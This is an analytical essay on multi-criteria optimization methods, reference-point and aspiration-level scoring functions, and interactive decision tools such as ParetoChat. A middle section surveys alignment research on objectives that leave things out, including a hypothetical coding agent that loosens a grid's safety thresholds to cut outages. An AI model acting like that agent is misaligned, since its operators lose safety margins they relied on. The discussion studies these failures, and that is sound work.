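Here ε is a small positive number, and the sum multiplied by ε is the augmentation term, the tie-breaker that Kallio and colleagues described. The first part of the score depends only on the criterion with the smallest surplus or largest shortfall, so a solution that maximizes that part alone may be only weakly efficient.

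In the workshop with wood for six chairs, (6,0) and (6,4) tie on the first part when the planner asks for (8,1). With the augmentation term at ε = 0.01, they score −2.03 and −1.99, so the program picks (6,4). Without that term, the result is certain to be efficient only if just one outcome reaches the maximum.

Ogryczak's 1994 comparison shows that ties matter in practice. When he restricted his small problem to whole numbers, minmax goal programming returned inefficient plans for six of the eight targets. In three of those cases, an efficient plan had the same largest deviation, but the software returned the inefficient one. For the target (0,0), for example, (4,5) and (5,5) both have a largest deviation of 5, and the software returned (5,5). Other software packages gave the same results.

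The size of ε determines how large a gain on one criterion must be to outweigh a loss on another. With two criteria and ε = 0.01, losing one unit of the worse criterion raises the score if the other gains more than 101 units. If a planner names the efficient outcome (10,0) and the workshop could also produce (9,150), the first scores 0 and the second scores −1 + 0.01 × 149 = 0.49, so the planner doesn't get the outcome he named. Ogryczak's 2001 paper describes the general restriction that, with a fixed ε, the method finds only plans whose trade-offs stay below a bound that depends on ε. Tanabe and Li mention a value of 0.000001, which raises the limit in the two-criterion case to about a million. Keeping the two steps separate removes the limit, but then no single number represents the quality of a plan.

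This method would keep improving past an attainable target even without the small augmentation term. For the target (4,2), the outcome (6,4) would still score 2 and the target would score 0. The augmentation term would matter much more in a function whose first part stopped rising at the target.

### Lowering every level by the same amount

If the planner lowers every aspiration level by the same amount t, each difference q_i − a_i rises by t. The smallest difference also rises by t, and with n criteria the sum rises by n·t. The new score of any plan is therefore

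s(q, a − t) = s(q, a) + t · (1 + n·ε)

The added amount is the same for every plan, so the order of the scores does not change and the program chooses the same plan as before.

The targets A (8,6) and C (4,2) differ by four chairs and four stools. With ε = 0.01, each plan's score rises by 4 × 1.02 = 4.08 when the planner changes from A to C:

| Plan | Score for target (8,6) | Score for target (4,2) |
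|---|---|---|
| (6,4) | −2.04 | 2.04 |
| (7,3) | −3.04 | 1.04 |
| (5,5) | −3.04 | 1.04 |
| (8,2) | −4.04 | 0.04 |
| (4,2) | −4.08 | 0 |

Both targets lead to (6,4), one from above and the other from below, and so would (2,0) or (100,98). Lowering both coordinates of a target by the same amount doesn't change the solution this method picks. The planner can tell the two targets apart only by the sign of the best score.

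The plan depends on the difference between the aspiration levels. In all these targets, the planner asks for two more chairs than stools, so the program moves along the same diagonal until it reaches the efficient edge of the feasible set. If he lowers only the stool level, moving the aspiration point from (4,2) to (4,0), the plan changes to (7,3), which has one more chair and one fewer stool and still uses all ten hours.

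Luque, Lopez-Agudo and Marcenaro-Gutierrez (2014), in *Equivalent reference points in Multiobjective Programming*, prove the general result for scores that multiply each difference by a positive weight. The plan then stays the same if the planner lowers the levels by amounts inversely proportional to their weights. If a chair counts twice as much as a stool, for instance, lowering the target by one chair and two stools leaves the plan unchanged. Their proof works with or without the augmentation term and makes no assumption about the shape of the feasible set. They suggest showing users these equivalent targets, so that users don't enter a new target that gives the same plan.

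The result can fail for achievement functions that weight surpluses and shortfalls differently. Suppose shortfalls in chairs and stools count equally, but above the target an extra chair counts three times as much as an extra stool. The program still returns (6,4) for the target (8,6), but for (4,2) it balances one extra chair against three extra stools and returns (5,5). If the ratio of surplus weight to shortfall weight is the same for every criterion, the first part of the score still ranks the plans in the same order, and only the choice among tied plans can change.

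Wierzbicki's 1980 function has a related problem. With ρ = 4, its only best plan for the target (8,6) was (6,4), whereas a range of plans tied for (4,2). For (2,0), the range widens to all plans from (4,6) to (8,2). The function that maximizes chairs and subtracts 4 for each missing stool is even more sensitive to the target, leading to (4,6) for (8,6) and (8,2) for (4,2). With these functions, the workshop uses all ten hours even when the target is uniformly lowered, but the lower target can change how it divides them between chairs and stools.

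The invariance also limits what an observer can learn about a person's aspirations. Barbati and Greco (2026), in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, propose to infer a person's weights and aspiration levels from comparisons between pairs of plans instead of asking for them. They note that such comparisons can identify only a family of aspiration points that all produce the same ranking. Two planners who rank plans by the score above, one aspiring to (4,2) and the other to (8,6), will answer every comparison the same way.

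## Lewandowski and Wierzbicki's function with two levels per criterion

Ogryczak and Lahoda's program improves on an attainable target because of a minus sign that the planner never sees. In Lewandowski and Wierzbicki's 1988 working paper, the function has a visible parameter, β, that controls what happens above the target. If β is zero, the score stops rising once a plan meets all the aspiration levels, but if β is positive, maximizing the function always improves on an easy target. The paper also defines quasi-satisficing in words, in a way that leaves the decision maker a choice.

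### The 1988 definition

Lewandowski and Wierzbicki define a quasi-satisficing decision maker as one who knows his objectives, the range within which he can achieve each, and the levels he aspires to. He may also state a reservation level for each objective, the lowest value he finds acceptable. While outcomes fall below his aspiration levels, he maximizes to reach them. Once those levels are attainable, he may keep maximizing or stop for a good reason, such as cooperation with others.

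They consider the choice most important where several parties decide independently. When one person or a united group decides, reaching the aspiration levels may strongly affect how they trade one objective against another, but it doesn't usually stop them from looking for an efficient plan.

The tragedy of the commons is one such situation. If a second workshop buys timber from the same small forest, a planner who stops at his target leaves some for the other workshop, which may do the same. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki also describe conflict escalation, which can occur when there are several stable outcomes and each party holds out for the one that favours it. The parties may then end up with an outcome worse than any of the stable ones. For repeated situations, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki mention "tit for tat", a strategy in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's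 last move.

An economist could reply that the planner should add cooperation to his utility function and maximize the new function. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki think this only avoids the analysis, because parties with such utility functions could still end up in situations like these. They also argue that people rank some values, such as preserving the Earth, above any amount of money, and that an ordinary continuous utility function cannot represent this ranking.

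Their other reason for holding back is that a person has to probe an unfamiliar situation to learn about it. In the 1960s, the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum formalized the trade-off between probing and optimizing as "dual control", in which the same decisions are used both to learn about a process and to control it well.

### Four fixed points for each criterion

A program that supports such a person needs a score. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki want the score to produce efficient plans when maximized and to depend explicitly on the person's levels. They also require that he can modify the score if he does not want to maximize.

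They start from fuzzy-set theory, which would give each criterion a degree of satisfaction between 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level. That scale is flat outside the two levels, so it cannot express how bad it is to miss a reservation level by a lot, or whether the person gains anything from exceeding his aspirations. They therefore extend it in both directions. Each criterion scores:

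- −γ at the bottom of its range, where γ is positive
- 0 at the reservation level
- 1 at the aspiration level
- 1 + β at the top of its range, where β is zero or positive

Straight lines connect these points. With r for the reservation level, a for the aspiration level, and lo and hi for the ends of the range, the satisfaction u_i with criterion i is

- u_i = γ · (q_i − r_i) / (r_i − lo_i), if q_i is below r_i
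- u_i = (q_i − r_i) / (a_i − r_i), if q_i lies between r_i and a_i
- u_i = 1 + β · (q_i − a_i) / (hi_i − a_i), if q_i is above a_i

The plan's score is the smallest u_i, so it is at least 0 exactly when the plan meets all the reservation levels, and at least 1 exactly when it meets all the aspiration levels. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki state that a decision maker with β = 0 "behaves in a strict satisficing way".

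### The workshop with two levels

Suppose the planner gives both chairs and stools a range from 0 to 10. His reservation levels are two chairs and one stool, and his aspiration levels are four chairs and two stools. The workshop still has ten hours. With γ = 1, the plans score as follows, and the columns for chairs and stools use β = 0.5:

| Plan | Chairs | Stools | Score with β = 0.5 | Score with β = 0 |
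|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (8,2) | 1.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (6,4) | 1.17 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1 |
| (5.7,4.3) | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1 |
| (5,5) | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.08 | 1 |
| (3,7) | 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (9,1) | 1.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,9) | −0.5 | 1.44 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With β = 0.5, the best plan has about 5.7 chairs and 4.3 stools. On the graph of chairs and stools, a bent line connects the bottom of the ranges (0,0), the reservation point (2,1), the aspiration point (4,2) and the top of the ranges (10,10). The two criteria are equally satisfied at every point on this line, and the best plan lies where it crosses the efficient edge. The last segment, from (4,2) to (10,10), adds eight stools for every six chairs. Meeting the target leaves four hours, and dividing them in the ratio 6 to 8 gives 1.7 more chairs and 2.3 more stools.

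Any positive β, whether 0.5 or 0.001, gives the same plan, because β multiplies the surplus of both criteria equally. With β = 0, every plan with at least four chairs and two stools scores 1, so the function gives no reason to choose one over another.

In this function, any two positive values of β rank all plans in the same order, so a planner who barely cares about extra furniture gets the same plan as one who cares a great deal. Only the reported numbers differ, so his choices between plans could show only whether β is zero. The size of β can matter slightly in computation. With β = 0.001, the best plan scores only about 0.0003 more than the target, and software that treats such small differences as ties might stop early.

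This limits another use of the function. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki argue that it is a cardinal utility function, one whose differences can be meaningfully compared in size, because it depends only on ratios of intervals, not on units of measurement. They suggest that a group could average its members' values of the function or compare them. But when one member exceeds his aspirations and another falls short, the average depends on β, whose value cannot be inferred from either member's choices.

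The reservation levels don't matter for this target either, because every good plan exceeds them. They matter when the aspirations are out of reach. If the planner aspires to (8,6) with the same reservation levels, the line from (2,1) to (8,6) crosses the efficient edge at about (5.8,4.2), where the score is 0.64. A best score between 0 and 1 means the workshop can meet all the reservation levels but not all the aspiration levels. A negative best score means even the reservation levels are out of reach.

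If a person states only one level for each criterion and the ranges are known, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki interpret that level as an aspiration. But their formula uses it as the reservation level and the top of the range as the aspiration level. The stated level then scores 0, the top scores 1, and β has no effect because no outcome can exceed the top. For a single target of (4,2), this version again gives (5.7,4.3), but it has no setting for strict satisficing.

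Like the plain function min(q_i − a_i) + ε·Σ(q_i − a_i), this one needs a small extra term to break ties in favour of efficient plans. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki add a small multiple of the average satisfaction because, they argue, most people would accept at least some compensation for a shortfall from large surpluses on other criteria. With this term, the size of β can affect the choice between a plan that falls slightly short on one criterion and a plan that doesn't, because β determines how much a surplus on another criterion counts.

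### Who decides where the surplus goes

Given the aspiration point, the way the program divides the extra four hours depends on the top of each range, which is not among the four levels the planner stated. If the planner says that the range for stools goes up to 20, the best plan changes from (5.7,4.3) to (5,5), although the workshop can make no more stools than before. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki say that the ranges can be rather broad as long as the decision maker accepts them as reasonable, but when the target is easy, a broad guess can change the best plan.

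Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007), in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, warn against setting bounds to infinity or to an arbitrary number such as ten billion. If the upper bound were ten billion stools, the workshop's best plan would be almost exactly (4,6), since nearly all the surplus would go into stools. Their own example is nuclear waste, a problem they doubt will last ten billion years, since people may find a new way to dispose of it within fifty.

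The same paper presents the two-level function on a scale from 0 to 10, which is familiar from expert scoring. A criterion normally scores 3 at the reservation level and 7 at the aspiration level. Converted to the 1988 scale, both γ and β are 0.75. Wierzbicki and colleagues require the score at the aspiration level to be strictly less than 10, so that there is always something to gain above that level. This rules out the earlier option of β = 0.

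Lewandowski and Wierzbicki let the decision maker rate the importance of each criterion, and the program sets the scores at the two levels accordingly. A criterion of high importance scores 2 and 6, and one of low importance scores 4 and 8. Lower scores give a criterion more influence because the overall score is essentially the smallest of the criterion scores. If chairs have high importance and stools low, the best plan for the workshop's target changes from (5.7,4.3) to about (7.3,2.7). The planner's aspirations are the same in both cases, and both plans exceed them.

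Wierzbicki and colleagues describe a version in which nobody states any levels. A dean ranking a school's laboratories, for example, may want a ranking that does not depend on his own preferences. For each criterion, the program sets the reservation level halfway between the worst value and the average, and the aspiration level halfway between the average and the best value. These aspiration levels are only points on a scale, not anyone's goals, so going past them conflicts with no one's wishes.

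### The efficiency axiom and incomplete lists

Lewandowski and Wierzbicki base their case for improving past an attainable target on their axiom of efficiency, which rules out inefficient outcomes for anyone certain that his list of criteria is complete. In the workshop example, such a person should reject (4,2), because (5.7,4.3) is higher on both criteria. The reasons for stopping in the 1988 definition must therefore concern something missing from the list, such as the timber left for the neighbour or the knowledge the workshop gains by experimenting.

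The traditional reason for stopping early also fits this pattern, because searching for a better plan takes time and money that the decision maker hasn't listed as outcomes. But Lewandowski and Wierzbicki reject this reason in their framework, because a person who knows his objectives can estimate the costs of information and computation and include them if they matter. They do accept that the list may have other gaps, especially early in the process, when he should expect to make mistakes in specifying his objectives and to learn from them.

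For the target (4,2), for example, the plain function returns a plan that leaves no free time for workers who value it. If the planner adds free hours as a third criterion with an aspiration level of three, the target uses nine of the ten hours. The program divides the remaining hour equally among the three criteria and returns about 4.3 chairs, 2.3 stools and 3.3 free hours, so the workers get slightly more free time than the planner requested. The two-level function with a range from 0 to 10 for free hours gives nearly the same plan.

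Lowering the targets for chairs and stools would not help the workers, because the two-criterion program uses all ten hours whatever the targets are. To protect an outcome from a program that keeps improving its criteria past their targets, the planner has to add that outcome as a criterion or impose a constraint.

Longer lists of criteria weaken the axiom, however. Once free hours are a criterion, every way of dividing the ten hours is efficient, since nobody can have more chairs, stools or free hours without giving up some of another. Wierzbicki and colleagues describe the same effect in their motivating application, which compares more than 30 energy technologies on about 40 criteria. With so many criteria, almost every option is efficient because it is better than the others at something. A complete list satisfies the axiom's condition, but with such a list the axiom may exclude few options.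 The choice then depends on the levels, the ranges and the form of the function.

### Agents that optimize part of the list

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a more general version of the missing free hours. Their model has a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot, representing any AI agent, whose objective includes only some of them. The person prefers more of every attribute, but a resource limit forces trade-offs between them.

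Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would improve its score, so the final state would not be the best. In the workshop, this step turns each free hour into another chair or stool.

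The theorem applies to any continuous objective that rises whenever one of its listed attributes rises. Lewandowski and Wierzbicki's compensated function meets this condition within its ranges if β is positive, whatever aspiration levels the planner chooses. With β = 0, the function stops rising at the aspiration levels, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that losing an unlisted attribute need not do much harm. If the workers care little about free time, (6,4) may be an excellent plan. The paper's second theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to states that are infeasible or undesirable, and at least one unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The workshop does not meet the second condition, because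 free hours cannot fall below zero.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100, but the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the others are at zero. The system's score rises throughout, from 4 to about 14.1.

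The second theorem depends on the shape of the person's preferences. To show that its condition can hold, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler set of assumptions, including additive separability: the value of each attribute does not depend on the amounts of the others. A reviewer of the version submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) found the mathematics correct but called separability "an incredibly strong assumption". Many real values doubtfully satisfy it, since a community's well-being, for example, probably affects how much its engagement is worth. The published theorem does not need separability, and neither does the result that unlisted attributes fall to their minimum.

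The paper also proposes remedies. If the robot keeps every unlisted attribute at its current level, any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. In the workshop, a rule that four hours must stay free would make the program return (4,2). But the robot would have to protect attributes that nobody has named. Alternatively, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals, always listing the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If the robot may waste resources, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

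Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) also found gains turning into losses in the experiments they report in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. When they trained agents on imperfect substitutes for the true reward in a wide range of simulated environments, optimizing the substitute beyond a critical point often reduced the true reward. This supports the general pattern in the recommendation example, but a frequent result is weaker than the theorem's guarantee.

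In a 2026 reply, Neth called the theorem insightful but objected that it considers only objectives that leave attributes out. An objective could instead respond to every attribute but be simpler than the person's real values. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report this objection in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and extend the analysis to such objectives. They find conditions under which some objective that responds to every attribute still leads to catastrophe. They define catastrophe as strong optimization driving human value to its worst level or below some chosen bound. Including every attribute is therefore not enough if the objective combines them badly.

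A simpler model in the same paper shows how small the error can be. A railway junction has two switches, so it has four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes two trains crash, 0. An agent that agrees on the first three but rates the crash 1 will choose the crash if it optimizes strongly enough. Cross and colleagues prove that whenever people rate no state as perfect, one wrongly rated state is enough for a catastrophic objective to exist. They prove that such an objective can pass a test of overall agreement with human values, but not that training is likely to produce it.

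In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective needs to be safe. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores outcomes will do worse than an uninformed agent unless the objective contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. In one of their hypothetical examples, a coding agent manages the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, and the objective doesn't include the safety margin, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and makes a major blackout more likely.

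Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the agent can't infer anything about one outcome's value from another's. That assumption doesn't fit the workshop, where anyone who values (5,4) can be expected to value (5,5) more. Their second theorem lets outcomes within a group share a value, but they argue that this is unlikely to reduce the required information enough.

They also prove that limited optimization can do better than either extreme. For any limit on the information, some imperfect objective and some moderate degree of optimization pressure let the agent outperform the uninformed starting point. They limit the pressure by penalizing the agent for moving away from its default behaviour. In the workshop, this would mean staying close to the current production plan, whereas β = 0 caps the score and lets the program choose any plan that reaches the cap.

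## Interactive use, where a person decides when to stop

The agents in these models act on their objectives without showing anyone a plan first. In Wierzbicki's reference-point methods, the program only makes proposals, which a person can turn down.

### The 1980 procedure

Wierzbicki set out the steps of the interactive procedure in 1980. The program first gives the decision-maker any information he wants about the model, such as the best level each criterion reaches when maximized alone. The decision-maker then states an aspiration point, and the program returns an efficient outcome and the plan that produces it.

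The program also returns one extra efficient outcome for each criterion. To find these neighbours, it measures the distance d between the aspiration point and the outcome it has just found. It then raises one aspiration level by d, leaves the other levels alone and maximizes the score again. For the workshop, with the plain function min(q_i − a_i) and d measured as the largest gap on either criterion, the procedure gives these plans:

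| Target | d | Main plan | Neighbour with chair level raised | Neighbour with stool level raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (8,6) | 2 | (6,4) | (7,3) | (5,5) |
| B (7,3) | 0 | (7,3) | (7,3) | (7,3) |
| C (4,2) | 2 | (6,4) | (7,3) | (5,5) |
| (2,0) | 4 | (6,4) | (8,2) | (4,6) |

Wierzbicki chose this rule so that a target far from the efficient frontier would give a broad picture of what is possible and a close one would give fine detail. A planner who sets a very low target therefore sees a wide range of plans.

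Every plan in the table uses all ten hours. The planner who asked for (4,2) sees three alternatives, none of which is (4,2). He can stop whenever he likes, but by then the program has already gone past his target, so stopping limits only the number of targets he tries.

The user may also decide that his target was too modest. If he sees (6,4) and raises his target to (7,4), which would take eleven hours, the program returns (6.5,3.5). He could reach any efficient outcome by moving the target, and Wierzbicki mentions refinements that would steer the sequence of targets towards the maximum of the user's utility function. Wierzbicki considers these refinements of secondary importance in practice because decision-makers "choose one of the generated alternatives soon", though he gives no figures for this. If he is right, users satisfice in Simon's sense of stopping early, but they choose among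 plans that are already efficient.

### Forests and chemical plants

Kallio and colleagues tested their program on a forest-sector model with two criteria for each of ten time periods. Wierzbicki mentions the model's use in a study of policies for Finland's forest industry. A target in this model consists of two curves over time. Wierzbicki thought this suited experienced analysts and economists, who often judge a whole curve better than a single number that summarizes it.

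Before the user states any target, the program computes a "neutral solution" for a target of zero on every criterion. In the workshop, a target of no chairs and no stools gives (5,5) with the plain function. The program then moves from the neutral solution to each target the user names. Kallio and colleagues, who built the program, found the approach "very satisfactory" and credited this partly to its simplicity.

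They also proposed that the program learn from the user's revisions. If he sees a plan and then names a target he prefers to it, the change from the plan to the target is a direction he likes. Assuming his utility is a weighted sum of the criteria, the program can keep only the efficient outcomes that some weights consistent with his revisions would select.

Assuming linear utility can change the result drastically. Suppose the planner sees (6,4) and names (7,2) because he would give up two stools for another chair. With a weighted sum, a chair must then be worth at least two stools to him, and the only efficient plan consistent with that is ten chairs and no stools, though he may have wanted only one more chair. Kallio and colleagues accept that utility is normally not linear, but they expect a linear function to be a fair approximation near the user's preferred outcome. They suggest discarding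 the user's oldest revisions if his revisions contradict each other, but they had not yet built this feature when they published the paper.

In *Methodology and Use of Multiple-Objective Decision Making in Chemical Engineering*, Grauer, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1982) paraphrase the program's message to a user whose target is too low as "you have underestimated the possibilities", followed by a plan that exceeds all the user's wishes. They leave aside targets that lie exactly on the efficient frontier, since a user is unlikely to hit it.

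Users who reject a plan have to work out why and then state a target that better reflects their wishes. Grauer and colleagues report that users usually accept a plan after about 10 to 20 rounds, which is a lot of work if they are supposed to choose "soon". During these rounds, users may also change the criteria, the constraints or the model.

The paper summarizes three applications. The first was the design of a twin-screw extruder, a machine for processing plastics, where the criteria were throughput, electricity demand and the quality of the plastic. The analysis indicated that computer-aided design could improve all three together. The second, a study of film hardening, used the amount of solvent recycled, as a measure of economy, and the quality of the photographic film. With only two criteria, the researchers could compute the whole efficient curve, which an engineer can use to find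 the most economical way to reach a given quality. The third was a plan for the structure of a chemical industry, judged by total cost, energy consumption and employment.

These summaries describe the efficient plans but not the targets people stated, so they don't show how any user reacted to a plan that exceeded their target. *Generating Efficient Alternatives for Development in the Chemical Industry*, by Dobrowolski, Kopytowski and colleagues, reports that the IIASA software was also used in a development programme for Poland's chemical industry.

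### Experiments on where people end up

If people accept a plan after a few rounds, the first plan they see may matter a great deal. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency of a starting value to pull later judgements towards it. Buchanan and Corner (1997) tested for it in *The effects of anchoring in interactive MCDM (multiple-criteria decision making) solution methods*. Their problem had three criteria and a continuous range of plans, and they used two interactive methods. One lets people search freely, and the other, by Zionts and Wallenius, infers weights from a person's choices between pairs of plans.

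Anchoring can also affect midvalue splitting, in which a person names the level of a criterion that lies halfway in value between two others. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* describes an experiment with 320 people in which the starting point the analyst provided could change the result. This task differs from choosing among finished plans, but like setting aspiration levels, it requires people to put numbers on what they want.

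Korhonen and Wallenius (1997) used experiments and practical experience to study how people behave when using interactive methods. Ceyhan (2026) summarizes their observations in *ParetoChat*. People return to plans they had discarded, make mistakes and gradually develop preferences they did not have at the start. They often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, or because losses matter more to them than gains. The plan they choose may depend on where they started and which plans they saw along the way.

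Sensitivity to losses could explain both the early stopping and the dependence on the starting point. Suppose the planner values a chair and a stool equally but feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain. If the program first shows him (6,4), moving to (7,3) means gaining a chair and losing a stool, which feels like a net loss. Every other move along the efficient edge feels the same way, so he stays at (6,4). If the program had first shown him (5,5), he would have stayed there. His acceptance of a plan is therefore weak evidence that it is the best one for him.

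From (4,2), though, he could gain furniture without losing any. NAUTILUS, a method that Miettinen and colleagues published in 2010, uses this. As Ceyhan describes it, the program starts from an inferior outcome and moves towards the efficient edge in steps, while the user guides the direction and sees how the criteria improve.

The two anchoring experiments concern the effect of a starting point. They don't test whether people would be content with an attainable target, or whether they raise their aspirations after seeing a surplus. An ordinary reference-point program would be poorly suited to testing contentment, because it never returns the target itself when a better outcome is available. An experimenter would have to show people the plan they asked for next to the improved one, and make clear what the improvement would make worse among the things the criteria leave out.

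### Stating a target in conversation

Ceyhan works for Just Eat Takeaway.com, a food-delivery company, and built ParetoChat for business users who find weights and aspiration levels hard to state. The user types a request in ordinary language, and a large language model converts it into a scoring method with numerical settings. The model can choose a weighted sum, a strict order of priorities or a reference point, and it can add limits on the criteria. Conventional optimization software then finds a plan, and the language model presents it and asks for feedback. This repeats until the user ends the session.

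In Ceyhan's example, the criteria are cost and average delivery time, and lower is better for both. The user asks for a balanced plan and gets one that costs €9,000 and averages 36 minutes. He then asks for a delivery time "somewhere around 30 minutes", and the program returns a plan that costs €25,000 and averages 34 minutes. He complains about the cost and asks for something in between. The program returns a plan that costs €14,000 and averages 35 minutes, and he saves it.

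A plan that took 30 minutes did exist, at a cost of 100,000. Ceyhan explains that the language model avoided it because the user had earlier asked for balance. But the user read only that the program had looked for a time as close as possible to 30 minutes, so he could easily conclude that 34 was the best available. In Wierzbicki's procedure, the user states a level for every criterion, and the sign of the best score shows whether he can have them all. Here he stated one level, the language model filled in the rest, and he did not learn that he could have 30 minutes at that cost.

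ParetoChat also gives up the guarantee of efficiency in some cases. To find a plan between two earlier ones, the language model may set both upper and lower limits on a criterion, which can exclude better plans. If the workshop's planner asked for a plan with at most five chairs and three stools, such a program could return (5,3) and leave two hours unused. Ceyhan accepts this drawback because the limits let users focus on one region, and notes that users can always ask whether a better plan exists. The limits also give a planner who wants to stop at a certain level a way to keep the program from going past it.

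### A simulated user

Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a language model in the role of the user, because experiments with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The simulated user did not know its preferences in advance. It could look up the score that a hidden value function gave each plan it received, and it used the scores to decide what to ask for next. It was told to continue until it was satisfied or ran out of ideas, for at most 15 rounds.

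Ceyhan compared ParetoChat with two established methods from DESDEO, an open-source package. One was a reference-point method that still returns the plans for perturbed targets along with the main one, as in 1980. The other was NIMBUS, in which the user marks each criterion as one to improve, keep or allow to worsen. One set of test problems involved choosing items for a knapsack of limited capacity, with three criteria and a value function that was a weighted sum. Each method had 30 runs:

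| Method | Plans examined, average | Runs that found the best plan | Average value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIMBUS | 17.8 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Reference-point method | 18.1 | 7 | 0.016 |
| ParetoChat | 6.1 | 1 | 0.042 |
| ParetoChat, at least 15 rounds requested | 10.9 | 9 | 0.017 |

The value gap is the difference in value between the chosen plan and the best available plan, as a share of the range of values among efficient plans. For the last row, Ceyhan replaced the instruction about when to stop with one to carry out at least 15 rounds. The simulated user then found the best plan nine times instead of once, with the same method and hidden preferences.

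The simulated user's result therefore depended heavily on one sentence in its instructions. The simulated user also doesn't resemble a person with an aspiration level, because its hidden score always rises when a criterion improves, however good that criterion already is. It stops because it expects no further progress or has used up its rounds. Ceyhan warns that real users may stop once they find a plan satisfactory, and that the hidden scoring functions are only a device for comparing methods.

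He also applied ParetoChat to past data from his company, which assigns orders to couriers. One case had 449 orders and 284 couriers, with pickup delay, delivery delay and travel time to the pickup as the criteria. The user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay, then twice asked to reduce it further. Each time the language model chose a weighted sum, which also gives some weight to the other criteria. It gave delivery delay strict priority only when the user named that method. The resulting plan had the same total delivery delay as the previous one, 285 minutes, but a longer pickup delay, because the company's software does not guarantee an optimal plan. Ceyhan concludes that users must be able to see and correct the settings.

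### Inferring a target from choices

Barbati and Greco propose a program that infers a user's weights and aspiration levels from his comparisons between plans, then keeps them fixed and searches for the highest-scoring plan he has not yet seen. It can repeat this search as long as unseen plans remain, so the user or the analyst has to decide when to stop.

Many aspiration points produce the same ranking, so Barbati and Greco add a step that picks one to show the user. It shifts all the weighted levels by the same amount until they are as close as possible to the weighted best values of the criteria taken separately, which in the workshop are ten chairs and ten stools. Suppose a planner aspires to (4,2), weights chairs and stools equally, and answers every comparison in line with the method's score. The step will then show him an aspiration point somewhere between (10,8) and (12,10). These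 points rank the plans exactly as (4,2) does, but reaching any of them would take at least 18 hours of work. The result doesn't show him that six hours would have met his target.

The method works less well for a planner who is truly indifferent above his target and would say that (4,2) and (6,4) are equally good. With the augmentation term, Barbati and Greco's score is always higher for (6,4), so no choice of weights and levels can reproduce his answer. The program treats the mismatch as an inconsistency in his preferences and minimizes it.

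Barbati and Greco offer a partial remedy. If the user can state an aspiration point, the program can either keep the inferred point close to it or adopt it outright and infer only the weights. Both options use the stated point, but the program still maximizes the same kind of score, so it would go past (4,2) as before.

### When nobody reviews the plan

Software at Ceyhan's company already assigns couriers on a regular schedule without human involvement, using weights or priorities that the company set in advance. Ceyhan plans to let managers explore past cases with ParetoChat, then to infer their preferences from the session records and supply those preferences to the real-time software.

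Such records would contain the managers' requests, saved plans and comments. They would show which trade-offs the managers preferred, but it would be harder to tell why someone stopped. A planner who accepts (6,4) may like it best, may be tired of looking, or may have needed only (4,2) and accepted the extra furniture because the program offered nothing else. Software that learns from this choice will pursue (6,4) in each case. Ceyhan suggests that the records could also reveal frustration or satisfaction, which would help identify the tired planner but probably not the one who needed only (4,2).

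Reviewing the plans also lets the planner protect things that are missing from the list, such as the workers' free time. Before work starts, he can reject a plan that fills all ten hours. If the program sends its plans straight to the workshop, he learns about the lost free time only when the workers complain.

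## Learning systems with aspiration levels

When software acts without a person reviewing its plans, its designer has to decide in advance what it does after reaching an aspiration level. In machine learning, the designer does this mainly through the score that guides training. Depending on the score and the search procedure, a system that has met its level may stop searching for better options, assign no extra value to them, or keep improving as if it had no level.

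### Agents that maximize an achievement function

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks its actions, to collect more reward. In *Divide and Conquer*, Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) train agents that receive several rewards at once, using an achievement function as the score. This function is the familiar minimum function with an augmentation term, applied after rescaling each criterion by its range.

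Their method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), looks for the whole set of efficient policies so that people can choose among them afterwards. The algorithm, rather than a person, sets the aspiration points. For each point, IPRO trains an agent to beat it on every criterion. If the agent succeeds, IPRO rules out every outcome that the new policy beats, and also every outcome that would beat the new policy, because none of those is feasible. If the agent fails, IPRO rules out every outcome above the point. It then takes a corner of the remaining region as its next aspiration point.

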